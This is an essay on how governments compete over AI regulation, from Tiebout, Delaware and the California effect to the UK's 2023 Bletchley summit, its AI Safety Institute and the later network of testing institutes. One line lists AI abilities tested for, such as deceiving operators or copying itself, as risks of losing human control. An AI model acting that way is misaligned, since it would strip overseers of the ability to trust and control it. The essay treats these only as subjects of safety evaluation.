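# How states compete to lead AI safety regulation, and the UK's bid to host it

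## What states compete for when they regulate AI

Regulatory competition occurs when governments set or change rules in light of what other governments do, to gain firms, influence or prestige. Economists and lawyers have studied it for seventy years, in local taxation, company law and pollution control. Regulatory competition over artificial intelligence (AI) is recent. Governments began publishing strategies for leading the world in AI in 2017, and within a few years many of them were trying to lead in controlling it. The European Union has since passed a general law on AI, the AI Act. The United Kingdom convened an international AI safety summit in November 2023. An intergovernmental AI organisation with its seat in Shanghai came into being in July 2026.

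The usual worries about this contest are a race to the bottom and fragmentation. In a race to the bottom, each government weakens its rules to avoid losing business to others, and all end up with weaker rules than they would jointly choose. So a government that drops a rule because the rule was bad is not taking part in such a race, even if its neighbours drop theirs too. Fragmentation means that one product or developer faces several sets of rules that differ or conflict. Either can occur without the other, since governments could all weaken their rules to the same level, and a developer could face ten sets of strict but different rules.

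States may also enter a race to the top, in which competition or copying makes rules stricter or regulators more capable. Companies practise regulatory arbitrage when they place an activity where the rules suit them best. How much they can do this largely determines whether states race to the top or to the bottom.

### Firms, followers and seats

Governments that regulate AI compete for at least three things: companies and investment, the adoption of their rules by others, and the chance to host the institutions that govern the technology. A government has reason to write quite different rules depending on which of these it wants, so it is a mistake to treat them as a single goal, as talk of "leading" on AI regulation tends to do.

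A government that wants to attract laboratories, data centres and engineers will try to make its country a cheap and predictable place to work. In *From a ‘Race to AI’ to a ‘Race to AI Regulation’*, the legal scholar Nathalie Smuha (2021) lists subsidies, tax rebates and fast-track migration for AI workers among the tools governments can use. She also counts a decision not to legislate as a form of regulation, since it leaves the matter to the market, social norms and developers' own design choices. This competition mostly pushes governments towards lighter rules, but investors also want to know what the law will be in five years, and clear, moderately strict rules may suit them better than a vague promise of leniency.

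A government that wants other countries to adopt its rules benefits from nearly the opposite approach, making binding rules early. Smuha explains the reasoning. Country A adopts requirements for AI systems, and its companies learn to meet them. Companies in country B that sell into A must also comply, at a cost that B's purely domestic companies avoid, so the exporters lobby their own government to impose the same requirements at home. B ends up with A's rules, and its companies are still catching up long after A's have absorbed the expense. A voluntary code wouldn't create this pressure, because foreign exporters wouldn't have to follow it. The usual model was the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, which many countries have imitated. Lawyers call the spread of EU rules beyond the EU, through global firms or other governments, the Brussels effect.

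The sequence requires a large consumer market open to foreign trade, as Smuha notes, so a small country cannot expect it to work. The lobbying step could also fail. B's exporters might press their government to attack A's rules as a trade barrier, or build a separate version for A and leave the rest of their business unchanged.

Finally, states compete to host the places where other governments meet. A hosting bid is a government's attempt to bring an international summit, body or secretariat to its territory, and many such bids came in quick succession in the autumn of 2023. In *Biden, Bletchley, and the emerging international law of AI* (2023), published in Verfassungsblog that November, Smuha wrote that the most interesting thing about President Biden's executive order on AI was its date, 30 October. The G7 leaders agreed guiding principles and a code of conduct for AI on the same day.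 On 26 October, a committee of the Council of Europe, the human rights organisation in Strasbourg, had met in plenary to negotiate an AI treaty. The British summit at Bletchley Park opened on 1 November, and on 3 November a United Nations committee adopted a draft resolution on autonomous weapons. Each forum was presenting itself as a venue for making international AI rules.

A host does not need strict rules at home. It supplies rooms, money, staff, expertise and a guest list, and other governments decide whether to come. They will care whether the host is competent and whether they can shape the outcome, and the host's domestic laws do not bind them. Strict domestic law could even count against a bid if laxer governments or AI companies suspected that the new institution would be used to export it. Biden's executive order shows how loosely a country's standing depends on the strictness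 of its rules. Smuha judged the order's requirements far weaker than those of the EU's planned AI Act, but still concluded that the United States had reclaimed leadership in the global regulatory arena. A government can easily adopt such a position and easily abandon it, and Biden's successor revoked the order in January 2025.

The main benefit of hosting a summit is the first say over its agenda, though guests also influence the outcome. The British government planned its summit around threats to humanity's survival from advanced AI, and critics complained that it was neglecting harms already under way. Vice-President Kamala Harris argued at Bletchley that discrimination, medical misdiagnosis and the loss of healthcare benefits through AI errors also feel existential to the people who suffer them. The final declaration covered both short-term and long-term risks.

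In technical standards bodies, states seek seats as a way to export their rules. Smuha reports that when two international standards organisations set up a joint subcommittee on AI, China and the United States fought over its leadership, because even a voluntary standard can favour companies that already comply with it.

A government may want all of these at once, but they can conflict. Rules strict enough to be worth copying may put off the companies it hopes to attract, while lighter rules that attract them give other countries little to copy. A seat appeals to a middle-sized country with a respectable research base and a limited market because it is the only one of these aims that requires neither a huge market nor an immediate decision about how strict to be.

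### Residents, shareholders and car makers

The theory of competition between governments began as a theory about suburbs. In the 1950s the economists Richard Musgrave and Paul Samuelson argued that no market-like mechanism can settle how much a government should spend on public goods, because rational taxpayers will understate what they want and hope to enjoy it at others' expense. Tiebout (1956), in *A Pure Theory of Local Expenditures*, answered that this holds for national governments but need not hold for local ones. A family leaving the city can choose between a town with expensive schools and a town with a municipal golf course. By moving or staying put, the family reveals what it wants, much as shoppers do by what they buy.

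Tiebout's argument rests on seven assumptions. Residents must be fully mobile and know what each town taxes and provides. They must have many towns to choose from, and jobs must not tie them down (he has everyone living on dividends). No town's services may help or harm its neighbours. Some fixed resource, such as a beach, must give each town an ideal population, and towns below that size must recruit residents while towns above it shed them. He then loosened several of these assumptions. If lifeguards win higher wages, taxes rise in beach towns, and a resident who is indifferent to the sea must decide whether the saving is worth the cost of moving. The more it costs to move, the worse the outcome matches what people want. The case for leaving each town to itself also weakens if towns affect one another, as when one fails to spray its elms against disease or neglects its policing. Tiebout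 accepted that for serious spillovers "some form of integration may be indicated", and he mentioned the state police and the FBI.

Tiebout's theory is harder to apply to the regulation of companies. In his model, the residents who pay taxes for a public beach also get to use it. A company choosing among countries pays the cost of complying with safety rules, but much of the protection goes to other people. Its choice is therefore evidence of what the company wants, but tells us little about what the public wants.

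The longest scholarly debate over this gap concerns American company law. A US company can register in any state, wherever its offices are, and that state's law then governs relations between its managers and shareholders. This is almost pure regulatory arbitrage, since only paperwork has to move. Delaware, though very small, has attracted a very large share of the big companies and gets part of its revenue from their fees. In 1974 William Cary, a law professor and former chairman of the US securities regulator, argued in the *Yale Law Journal* that Delaware had won by giving managers what they wanted at shareholders' expense. He called the process a "race for the bottom" and proposed federal minimum standards.

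Ralph Winter replied three years later that Cary had forgotten the capital market. He argued that if a state's law lets managers cheat, investors will pay less for the shares of companies registered there. Those companies then raise money on worse terms and fall behind rivals, and eventually someone buys them cheaply and replaces the managers. Managers therefore have reason to pick a law that shareholders like, and states have reason to supply one. From the 1980s onwards, Roberta Romano added evidence that share prices did not generally fall when companies announced a move to Delaware, and in some studies rose. She also argued that companies trust Delaware because it depends too heavily on their fees to let its law and courts deteriorate. Later scholars doubted that there was much of a race in either direction. In the early 2000s about half of listed US companies had registered outside Delaware,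 most of them in the state of their headquarters, and no other state was making a serious effort to attract companies away from it.

Winter's mechanism is the useful part of this debate for AI because it shows that competition is harmless only if the people whom the rules protect can penalise a company for choosing bad ones. Shareholders can do that, at least roughly, through the share price. Someone whose hospital loses its records to an AI-assisted cyberattack may be neither a shareholder nor a customer of the developer, and would then have no price through which to penalise it. Winter's reply to Cary therefore does not apply to harms of that sort, whatever its merits in company law.

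Another line of research starts from the observation that rules have often become stricter as trade has grown. In 1995 the political scientist David Vogel proposed what he called the "California effect", after the state whose limits on car exhaust other states went on to match. It counters the argument, given in full by Schneiberg and Bartley (2008), that nation-states must cut taxes, deregulate their markets and more or less dismantle themselves to keep investment. Perkins and Neumayer (2010), in *Does the ‘California effect’ operate across borders?*, describe how the effect works. A large, strict market bars products that fail its standards, which world trade rules allow under some conditions. Foreign manufacturers redesign their products to keep their sales. They then ask their own government for the stricter rule, because they would rather build one version than two and because the rule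 would hurt domestic competitors that never learned to meet it.

In the 1980s, German car makers exported heavily to the United States and already built cars that could meet its tougher emission limits. When public alarm over acid rain led the German government to seek stricter limits across the European Community, the car makers had a commercial reason to accept the change, since several of their European rivals were less prepared for it.

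Perkins and Neumayer tested for this effect in developing countries' car emission standards, counting only trade in cars and car parts and weighting exports by the strictness of the country that received them. Countries that exported more to strict markets tended to have stricter standards themselves, and foreign investment in a country's car industry was also associated with stricter standards. Earlier statistical studies had given mixed results, which Perkins and Neumayer attribute to cruder data that lumped together all trade with all partners. They acknowledge that cars are a favourable case, because the industry trades heavily across borders and gains a great deal from building a single model. Fredriksson and Millimet (2002), in *Is there a ‘California effect’ in US environmental policymaking?*, looked instead at what American states' pollution rules cost overall between 1977 and 1994,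 and found "at best a minor role for California". The two findings are compatible, because total spending on pollution control includes what factories pay to reduce their own emissions, and importing states can't turn away a car because of pollution from the factory that made it.

*Dynamics of Regulatory Change*, the introduction to a collection of essays that grew out of Vogel's book, states that virtually all scholars who have examined the race to the bottom dispute it. The essays found some movement towards stricter standards, though countries continued to differ considerably. Perkins and Neumayer mention a less visible version of the race-to-the-bottom argument, "regulatory chill", in which governments keep their existing standards but hesitate to raise them. Any study in this literature that looks for repealed laws will miss this effect.

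### Smuha's three questions

Smuha applied these ideas to AI in a paper she finished in late 2020, before the European Commission proposed its AI Act. She argues that the race to AI leads to a race to regulate it. Countries want the economic gains from AI, but people and businesses hesitate to use systems they do not trust. Rules that reduce the risks and make the law predictable may therefore speed adoption, which gives countries competing over AI a reason to compete over its regulation too. She then asks whether regulatory competition over AI is possible, whether it is happening, and whether it is desirable.

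She doubts that competition can lead to good rules for AI. She takes from the literature five conditions under which competition should lead to good rules, and checks whether AI meets each one.

- States must be free to make their own rules. They were, since no international body could bind them on AI.
- Companies and governments must be able to compare regimes. In practice the relevant law is spread across privacy, liability, tax, health and a dozen other fields, and only those who can pay specialised lawyers get a clear view of it.
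- Governments must be able to change course quickly. A town council can. A union of 27 member states finds it harder.
- Switching countries must be cheap. Smuha thought the costs for AI far from negligible, given the energy infrastructure that large systems need, the legal obstacles to moving a company's registration, and tightening immigration regimes.
- One country's rules, or lack of them, must not do much damage elsewhere. She thought such damage quite likely.

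Competition needs these conditions to work well. Governments may still compete without them, but there is less reason to trust the result. When relocation is expensive, governments face less pressure to find better rules, but also less pressure to abandon good ones.

Smuha observed that governments, including those of Japan, Canada, China, Singapore, Australia and Dubai, were rushing to publish their own guidelines, and that the EU had announced binding legislation. At the same time, their principles were becoming more alike. The OECD, whose members are mostly rich countries, adopted common principles in May 2019, and a month later the G20, which includes China and Russia, endorsed a set that drew on them. She concluded that the feared race to the bottom had not fully materialised, partly because customers reward companies they trust. She cites a survey by the consultancy Capgemini in which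 consumers said they would be more loyal to companies with ethical AI and spend more with them. This is weak evidence, because such surveys only record what people tell an interviewer. Daniel Castro, a critic she also cites, had already argued that nobody wants to buy an "ethical" smart toaster. Even if customers do pay for trust, they pay for their own safety and not for other people's.

States also gave up little by converging on principles that bound no one. In her November 2023 Verfassungsblog essay, Smuha described a fiercer race with higher stakes. By then China had issued binding rules on recommendation algorithms, deepfakes and generative AI, the EU's proposal was close to adoption, and Canada had put forward a bill, which later lapsed. She thought it was too early to tell whether efforts at global harmonisation would prevent a race to the bottom or legitimise one.

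Smuha's discussion of desirability contains the best case for letting governments compete. Common global rules would protect people wherever they live and remove the temptation to undercut other countries, but nobody yet knows which rules work. If every country adopts the same requirement and it does harm, the harm is worldwide and the correction is slow, particularly where the agreement punishes countries that deviate. A mediocre rule is in one respect worse than a harmful one, because with no rival model in operation there is no evidence that a better one exists. Smuha adds that AI will affect countries differently. An economy full of easily automated jobs has different problems from a rich one, and rules designed for the rich one may suit it poorly.

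She also objects to convergence itself. Governments with different values may agree only on the minimal protection that the most reluctant of them will accept, and an agreement without enforcement lasts only as long as political goodwill does. But experiments can also do harm. A badly set local tax drives some residents out of a town, whereas a badly set rule on AI may lead to discriminatory loan decisions or wrong diagnoses while the government learns. She proposes that countries harmonise where one country's failure to regulate hurts others and compete elsewhere, ideally with common minimum standards. This division is sensible, but it depends almost entirely on knowing which harms cross borders.

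### Two countries

An invented example helps show when competition weakens or strengthens safety rules. Two similar countries each choose strict or lax safety rules for AI. Hosting an AI industry is worth 10 to each country, and strict rules reduce this by 2 for a country that adopts them. If only one country is lax, it draws business worth 2 from the other. Each lax country also causes expected harm of 6, say from accidents or misuse, which the two countries share equally.

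If both countries are strict, each starts with 10, loses 2 to the rules and ends with 8. If both are lax, each avoids that loss but suffers 3 in harm from its own industry and 3 from its neighbour's, and ends with 4. If only one is strict, the lax country gains 2 in captured business but suffers 3 in harm from its own industry, and ends with 9. The strict country loses 2 to its rules, 2 in business and 3 in harm from its neighbour's industry, and ends with 3.

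Now suppose that strict countries bar products that break their rules. Companies no longer gain anything by moving to the lax country, so it attracts no business, and its industry loses 3 in sales to the strict one. The lax country now gets 10 − 3 − 3 = 4. Its strict neighbour keeps its business and gets 10 − 2 − 3 = 5.

| A country's own choice | Payoff if the other is strict | Payoff if the other is lax |
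|---|---|---|
| Strict, open markets | 8 | 3 |
| Lax, open markets | 9 | 4 |
| Strict, with strict countries barring unsafe products | 8 | 5 |
| Lax, with strict countries barring unsafe products | 4 | 4 |

With open markets, each government does better with lax rules whatever the other does. It gets 9 instead of 8 if the other is strict, and 4 instead of 3 if the other is lax. Both therefore choose lax rules and get 4, although they would get 8 each if both were strict. This is a race to the bottom in the exact sense, and it can start even when neither government is foolish or corrupt. Once strict countries can bar products, strict rules become the better choice in both cases, giving 8 instead of 4 if the other country is strict and 5 instead of 4 if it is lax. This is roughly Vogel's account of car exhaust rules, without the lobbying.

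Most of the reversal comes from ending the drain of business. Even if the lax country lost no sales, it would get 7 against a strict neighbour, which is less than 8. The lost sales widen that gap. But the strict country still suffers its 3 of harm when its neighbour is lax, because barring products does not stop a cyberattack or an escaped pathogen.

### What has to be true

The downward race depends on business being able to move. If the lax country could draw nothing from its neighbour, it would get 7 against a strict one instead of 9, and strict rules would win even if no products were barred. With the other numbers unchanged, the tipping point is a drain of 1. It is uncertain whether AI is above or below that point. Smuha wrote that empirical evidence on how easily companies can switch countries was lacking, and the answer probably differs between a data centre, a research team and a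 company's legal registration. Governments' beliefs matter as much as the facts, since a minister who expects companies to leave will act on that expectation. *To Regulate or Not*, a theoretical study of an idealised AI race, makes a similar point about the race for the technology itself, arguing that belief in the race can have consequences that make it real.

The harm must also cross borders. If each country bore the full harm of 6 from its own lax industry and none from its neighbour's, a lax country facing a strict one would get a payoff of 6 instead of the 8 it would get under strict rules, so lax rules would lose their appeal. In the open-market game, lax rules are tempting only if more than a third of the harm falls abroad. Smuha thought that most damage from poor rules on matters such as privacy or data quality falls on a country's own people, who will in time demand protection. She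 made exceptions for systems built purely for export and systems for use against foreigners, as in election meddling, cyberattacks or war. A race to the bottom therefore looks less likely for discrimination in hiring. But for the most severe risks that people attribute to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, the share of harm that falls abroad could be very large.

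Governments may also misjudge the harm or not regard it as harm, as Smuha points out, and effects that appear only in the long run are especially easy to miss. Suppose the true harm is 6 but governments act as if it were 3. Barring products then no longer makes strict rules the better choice in every case. A country still prefers strict rules if its neighbour is strict, by 8 to 5.5, but it now prefers lax rules if its neighbour is lax, by 7 to 6.5. It is stable for both countries to be strict or for both to be lax, and which outcome they reach depends on who moves first and whether the other follows. An early mover, or a summit at which governments can commit together, could therefore make a real difference.

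The assumption most open to doubt for AI is that a country can bar products. Inspectors can turn back a car at a port, and a government can forbid a company to sell access to a model. But if the developer has published the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, anyone can copy them across a border in an afternoon. Exclusion also hurts the country that imposes it, because its users go without a useful product. The example leaves out this loss, and if it exceeds 1, strict rules are no longer the best reply to a lax neighbour. A country with good AI developers of its own might bear the loss easily, but one that depends on foreign models for its hospitals and software industry might not, which would make its threat to exclude them less believable.

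Finally, the figures assume that strict rules are worth having. *To Regulate or Not* gives some reason to be careful about that assumption. It models developers choosing how much attention to give safety, not governments, but it finds that regulation helps only under certain combinations of risk and timing. When one developer can reach dominance quickly, those who ignore safety win at society's expense. When the race is long, society does better under some conditions if developers take more risks. In the two-country example, if strict rules reduced a country's payoff by 7 instead of 2, two strict countries would get 3 each, while two lax countries would still get 4 each. Both governments would then loosen their rules, and both countries would be better off.

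## The UK's 2023 bid to be the home of AI safety regulation

In March 2023, less than three months before Britain bid to be the home of AI safety regulation, its Conservative government published a white paper, the kind of policy document that usually comes before a law. *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2023) proposed no AI regulator and, to begin with, no AI legislation. Existing regulators would apply five principles in their own fields, covering safety, transparency, fairness, accountability and people's ability to contest decisions. The principles had no legal force. Ministers expected to require regulators to "have due regard" to them at some later date, but would drop this plan if the voluntary version seemed to work.

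The white paper was mainly a bid for companies. Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, wrote in the foreword that leaving the EU had freed Britain to choose its own approach, which would be a "strong incentive" for foreign AI businesses to set up there. The government argued that legislating too early could burden them. But it also proposed its five principles in response to complaints from companies that AI fell under a patchwork of laws, and that without rules cutting across sectors they could not be sure what applied to them.

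Ministers also expected their principles to "influence the global conversation", but the principles added no legal requirements and did not change the territorial reach of existing law. A foreign developer selling into Britain would have had no new rules to follow, so ministers could not count on the lobbying by exporters that Smuha described. Any British influence would have to come from persuasion in technical standards bodies, trade talks and international meetings.

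### From the White House to London Tech Week

By early summer the government was talking much more about the dangers of AI. In May the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in Downing Street. Soon afterwards dozens of experts warned that AI might endanger humanity, as pandemics and nuclear weapons do. On 7 June, while Sunak was in Washington, his office announced an AI safety summit for that autumn in a press release titled *UK to host first global summit on Artificial Intelligence*.

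Sunak wanted American backing, and he got it the next day. In *The President's News Conference With Prime Minister Rishi Sunak*, Biden (2023) said he was looking to Britain "to lead that effort" by bringing together a group of nations to work out how to deal with AI. He was supporting a meeting and did not offer Britain a permanent body. Sunak also presented Brexit as an advantage because it let Britain regulate AI "more quickly and flexibly". A BBC reporter asked whether the economic agreement the two leaders had just announced was an admission that Sunak had failed to get the full free trade deal his party had aimed for.

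Much of Sunak's (2023) *PM London Tech Week speech*, given on 12 June, was a sales pitch to technology companies. He covered tax, visas and stock market rules before turning to AI safety, when he said he wanted Britain to be the "geographical home" of global AI safety regulation as well as its intellectual home. He promised £100 million for an expert taskforce, which he described as more than any other government was putting into AI safety. Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed to give "early or priority access" to their models for research and safety purposes. Time later reported that Sunak had secured this promise from the heads of the labs himself. In the speech, he also compared the coming summit to the UN's annual climate conferences.

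Sunak did not explain what the "home" of AI safety regulation would contain. No treaty body or global AI regulator existed for the UK to host, and he did not propose one. Reuters' *UK PM Sunak pitches Britain as future home for AI regulation* (2023) reported his ambition alongside the UK's March decision to split responsibility for AI among existing bodies instead of creating a new one.

On 12 June 2023, Sunak counted the taskforce's whole £100 million as safety spending, although the taskforce's purpose was still changing. Albert Sanchez-Graells, a professor of economic law at the University of Bristol, noted on the law blog Inforrm that the government had set up the taskforce in March to secure "sovereign capabilities" in foundation models, the large models that companies adapt to many uses, and to spread their adoption. He called it a push for a "British ChatGPT". In the press release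 of 7 June, its job was still to help build and adopt the next generation of safe AI. *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce*, the government's announcement that the technology investor would be chair, put safety research first. The taskforce did later become the safety body Sunak had described.

### What Britain stood to gain

The government's stated reasons for the bid were largely commercial. Its summit announcement ranked Britain third in AI, behind the United States and China, and said the sector contributed £3.7 billion to the economy and employed 50,000 people. It also said Britain could act faster outside the EU. At Tech Week, Sunak argued that leading on AI also meant leading on AI safety. When ministers founded a safety institute that November, they wrote that it would make Britain a "global hub for safety research" and deepen the country's stake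 in a strategically important technology. They also expected safer systems to speed up the adoption of AI at home.

The size of the British market probably mattered too, though it does not feature among these reasons. Britain has fewer than 70 million people and the EU about 450 million. A developer might redesign a model worldwide to meet EU rules, but it would be more likely to delay the British release if only British rules required changes. The government could, however, offer a summit immediately, without taking a bill through Parliament. Google DeepMind also has its headquarters in London, an advantage few other middle-sized countries could match. Ministers could consult people who built the most advanced models and could hope to hire some of them.

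There is little evidence that the bid attracted companies. The government pointed out that OpenAI and Anthropic had just opened London offices, but both did so in May, before the government announced the summit. On the day of the announcement, Palantir, an American data company, chose Britain as its European headquarters for AI development. But it already employed more than 800 people in the country, and its chief executive credited London's software engineers for the choice.

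Only commentators discuss the domestic politics behind the bid. In TelecomTV's *UK prime minister Sunak stakes claim to AI fame*, the editor, Martyn Warwick, wrote that Sunak seemed desperate for good news, with troubles at home growing daily and a need to show that Britain still mattered after Brexit. Warwick cited no document or official to support this. Sanchez-Graells suspected a calculated attempt to steer global standards in directions that would suit the British technology sector, and had somewhat more evidence, since the taskforce had begun as an industrial project. Neither showed that Sunak's alarm was insincere, and he could have been worried about AI and still pleased to host a summit on it.

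### What the Bletchley Park summit produced

About 150 people attended the summit on 1 and 2 November 2023. The 28 countries represented and the European Union agreed a joint statement, published by the UK government as *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). The countries included the United States, China, India, Brazil, Saudi Arabia, Kenya and Nigeria, and New Zealand joined the declaration in October 2024. They accepted that the most capable AI models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", deliberately or by accident, and named cybersecurity and biotechnology as particular concerns. They promised to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and to develop their own policies, which might differ from country to country. They planned to cooperate further through existing international forums and more summits, and did not create a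 new organisation that Britain could host.

Matt Clifford, Sunak's representative for the summit, defended the outcome a week later to MPs on the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee (*Oral evidence*, 2023). He admitted that the negotiators had had to keep the declaration "relatively high-level", but said the organisers would probably have settled for putting AI safety on the international agenda if asked in the summer.

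China's presence was a change from the original plan, or at least from the original publicity. In June, Downing Street had described a gathering of "likeminded countries", TelecomTV reported. China took part in all of the first day and in the ministers' discussions on the second, and it backed both the declaration and a plan for an international scientific report. It was absent from one session, in which Sunak met allied governments and AI companies to discuss testing. Clifford told MPs that China's absence did not reflect a disagreement. He said Chinese AI companies had no customers outside China and Western ones had none inside it, so the two sides had no companies in common to test.

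One of the MPs, Aaron Bell, replied that this could change, and it has. Chinese developers now publish the weights of powerful models for anyone to download, so a testing arrangement without China leaves out models that people in Britain can use. In 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute found that two of these Chinese models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier.

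It is unclear exactly what the companies promised in the testing session, because accounts of the agreement differ in strength. The participants were Britain, nine other countries, the EU and the main Western developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI. According to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023), the participants "agreed to state-led testing" of the next generation of models before release. Clifford gave MPs a similar account and called the agreement a landmark. But the wording the participants adopted, published as the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), is much softer. They "recognised the importance" of working together on testing, and governments "plan, depending on their circumstances" to invest in their ability to do it.

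That text does not commit any company to giving a specific model to a specific government by a specific date. The companies may well have promised more in private, and Clifford mentioned separate access agreements with Britain. But no published commitment was precise enough for outsiders to check whether a company had kept it, which was bound to cause arguments later.

Some participants wanted to go much further. Several thought that voluntary commitments would eventually have to become law. Others suggested that developers should have to prove a model safe before deploying it, or that governments should test models during training. A home of global AI safety regulation might have administered rules like these, but the chair's summary deferred them to the next summits, in South Korea and France.

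The scientific report brought Britain closer to hosting an international institution. The government commissioned Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, to chair a review of research on the capabilities and risks of advanced AI. Experts from all the participating countries would advise him. Clifford compared the project, with some reservations, to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN body that assesses climate science. Bengio's team was to summarise existing research and make no policy recommendations. Its secretariat would be based in the new British institute. Running a secretariat gives a country modest influence, mostly over staffing and organisation, but the work continues after the summit.

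### Testing by consent

Sunak launched the AI Safety Institute on the second day of the summit, building it out of the taskforce. The UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* described it as a "global hub" and listed the United States, Singapore and Google DeepMind among its partners. The government renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025, keeping the acronym AISI.

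Ministers set out its work in the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023). AISI would test advanced models, carry out safety research, and pass information between companies, governments and researchers. Its first tests would probably cover four areas:

- whether a model could help someone commit cybercrime or acquire weapons
- harm to society, such as bias, manipulation and damage to democracy
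- how well a model's safeguards held up against attack
- abilities that might lead to a loss of human control, such as deceiving operators or making copies of itself.

Ministers wrote in the same paper that AISI "is not a regulator". It would not declare any system safe or be responsible for release decisions, and companies would share information with it voluntarily. If its staff found that a model gave real help to someone trying to make a pathogen, they could warn the developer and ministers but could not stop the release themselves.

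Clifford's evidence suggests part of the reason a company would agree to be tested. OpenAI had spent six months testing GPT-4 before release, but it had no serious competitor at the time, and he expected commercial pressure to make such long testing harder. He also argued that companies cannot properly test for the most serious security risks because they lack the state's knowledge of cyber and biological threats. AISI could offer them that knowledge, and its access agreements kept its test inputs out of future versions of the models, so the tests would not teach those models dangerous information. A company could therefore get a check that it was unable to perform itself. AISI had no power to forbid anything, which probably made access easier to obtain but also meant that a company could refuse.

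Doubts about access arose within months. In May 2024 the Commons science committee said it was "concerned" by suggestions that AISI had been unable to test some models before release, Computer Weekly reported. The committee added the caveat "if true" and asked the government to say which models AISI had tested. A clearer case followed in March 2025, when Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without giving AISI access beforehand, as Time later confirmed. Google DeepMind was one of the three labs whose cooperation Sunak had announced at Tech Week.

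A legal duty to submit models for testing would have closed this gap in theory. But to enforce it against a foreign developer, Britain would ultimately have had to threaten to keep the model off the British market, and that threat is hard to believe from a country that relies on foreign models. Britain may have got more access by asking than it would have got by legislating. Without a statute behind it, AISI had a technical staff of more than 100 by 2026 and advertised "priority access to top models".

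### The copies and the network

Other governments soon set up their own institutes. Opinio Juris' *The UK’s Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* (2025) lists seven in the two years after Bletchley, in the United States, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, Canada, France and India. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, governments declared that they intended to cooperate on AI safety science. Their institutes and equivalent offices launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) in San Francisco on 21 November 2024.

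The network has ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. India, which has an institute, and China are not members. In December 2025, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), dropping the word "safety". Britain became Network Coordinator at the same time. This is probably the closest Britain has come to the role Sunak described, although the members have held their meetings in San Francisco, San Diego and Seoul.

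The spread of institutes fits part of the definition of a race to the top, since copying gave more governments some ability to examine AI models for themselves. The best evidence comes from July 2026, when the AI Security Institute announced the network's first joint guidance, written for independent testers, in *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). It covers how to choose benchmarks, make results comparable, and draw out a model's full capabilities. Singapore's institute wrote separately about testing whole AI systems rather than the models inside them. Canada's wrote about what testers should publish and what they should hold back, and France's about what to test first when time and access are short. This looks like a sensible division of labour, at least for writing about methods.

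However, Opinio Juris judged the British institute to be the only well-resourced one, so most of the institutes that copied it were much weaker. An extra institute also does not make any rule stricter. Governments got better at finding out what models could do, but they did not necessarily gain any new power to act on what they learned.

The institutes also duplicate each other's work. The Centre for Future Generations' *The AI Safety Institute Network* found that each country decides for itself how its institute should function, and that the institutes work on much the same things, namely model evaluations, codes and standards, and international coordination. It also points to each country's desire to shape international AI governance, which could lead a government to found an institute even if the world doesn't need another. If ten institutes ask the same few developers for the same unreleased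 model and run the same tests, most of that effort is wasted, and each extra copy or access point is another chance for the model to leak.

Some repetition is worth funding, however. A second institute can catch the first's mistakes if their methods are comparable, and the network took twenty months to publish joint guidance on comparability. A government also needs some experts of its own to judge whether to believe a foreign institute's report, but it probably does not need a full testing laboratory. On balance, the network looks like a modest race to the top in expertise, with a fair amount of duplication that should shrink if members start to rely on each other's test results.

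### Nothing to export

The most serious criticism of the bid in 2023 was that Britain had no rules worth copying. Before Sunak's visit to Washington, reports suggested that he would offer a model less "draconian" than the EU's but stricter than anything in the United States. Sanchez-Graells replied that principles with no legal force could hardly count as strict. The Information Commissioner's Office, one of the regulators that would have to apply them, had already pointed out shortcomings in the white paper. Japan had taken a similar approach since 2019, the EU had nearly finished its AI Act, and Washington and Brussels had just set up three joint expert groups on AI. Sanchez-Graells could not see what Britain would add, and advised it to establish effective protections at home first.

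The same article is less convincing on the risks of AI. Sanchez-Graells wrote that experts agreed that the risk of human extinction from AI was close to zero, but dozens of leading experts had recently signed a public warning about that risk. His argument about exports does not depend on this claim, however. Warwick mocked the idea that the world would defer to a "mid-sized country" slightly smaller than Oregon, though land area has little to do with a country's influence in AI.

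MPs had a related worry about timing. In August 2023 the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *The governance of artificial intelligence* urged the government to bring in a "tightly focused AI Bill". In a passage quoted by Computer Weekly, the committee warned that if Britain passed no new law for three years, the EU's AI Act could become "the de facto standard" and be hard to displace. The committee thought Britain was about to give the EU the early-mover advantage that Smuha describes.

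The government answered the objection about size by saying that Britain ranked third in the world in AI. It defended the lack of binding rules by arguing that premature legislation would burden companies and make it harder to respond as the technology changed. The founding paper for AISI contains a better version of this argument, which is that the government must first understand what advanced models can do so that this knowledge can inform regulation. Viscount Camrose, the AI minister, later conceded to a UK parliamentary committee that the tone of the white paper, "if not the substance", had perhaps stressed innovation at the expense of safety. He said much of the government's effort since then had gone into the taskforce, the institute and the summit.

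The critics were right that Britain had no binding AI rules for anyone to adopt, but they missed that other governments might copy an institution instead. A testing institute is easier to copy than a law because it puts no obligations on companies. The plan to gather evidence first and regulate later is harder to judge, since it only makes sense if the evidence can eventually lead to regulation. Sunak seems to have given up on regulating later. By November 2025, when he was out of office, he had told the columnist Parmy Olson that "the right thing to do here is not to regulate". According to Olson (2025), in *ChatGPT Has Been Handed the Right to Self-Rule*, his reason was that companies such as OpenAI were working well with the researchers in London who tested their models.

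## The UK since 2025: no frontier AI law, and a proposed global compact

Labour won the general election of July 2024 after promising binding rules for the handful of companies building the most powerful AI models, a kind of law that Sunak had put off. The King's Speech that month, which set out the new government's legislative plans, was more cautious. Ministers would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation", but they listed no AI bill. In November Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, said he would legislate within a year to turn the labs' voluntary testing agreements into legal duties and give AISI some independence from ministers.

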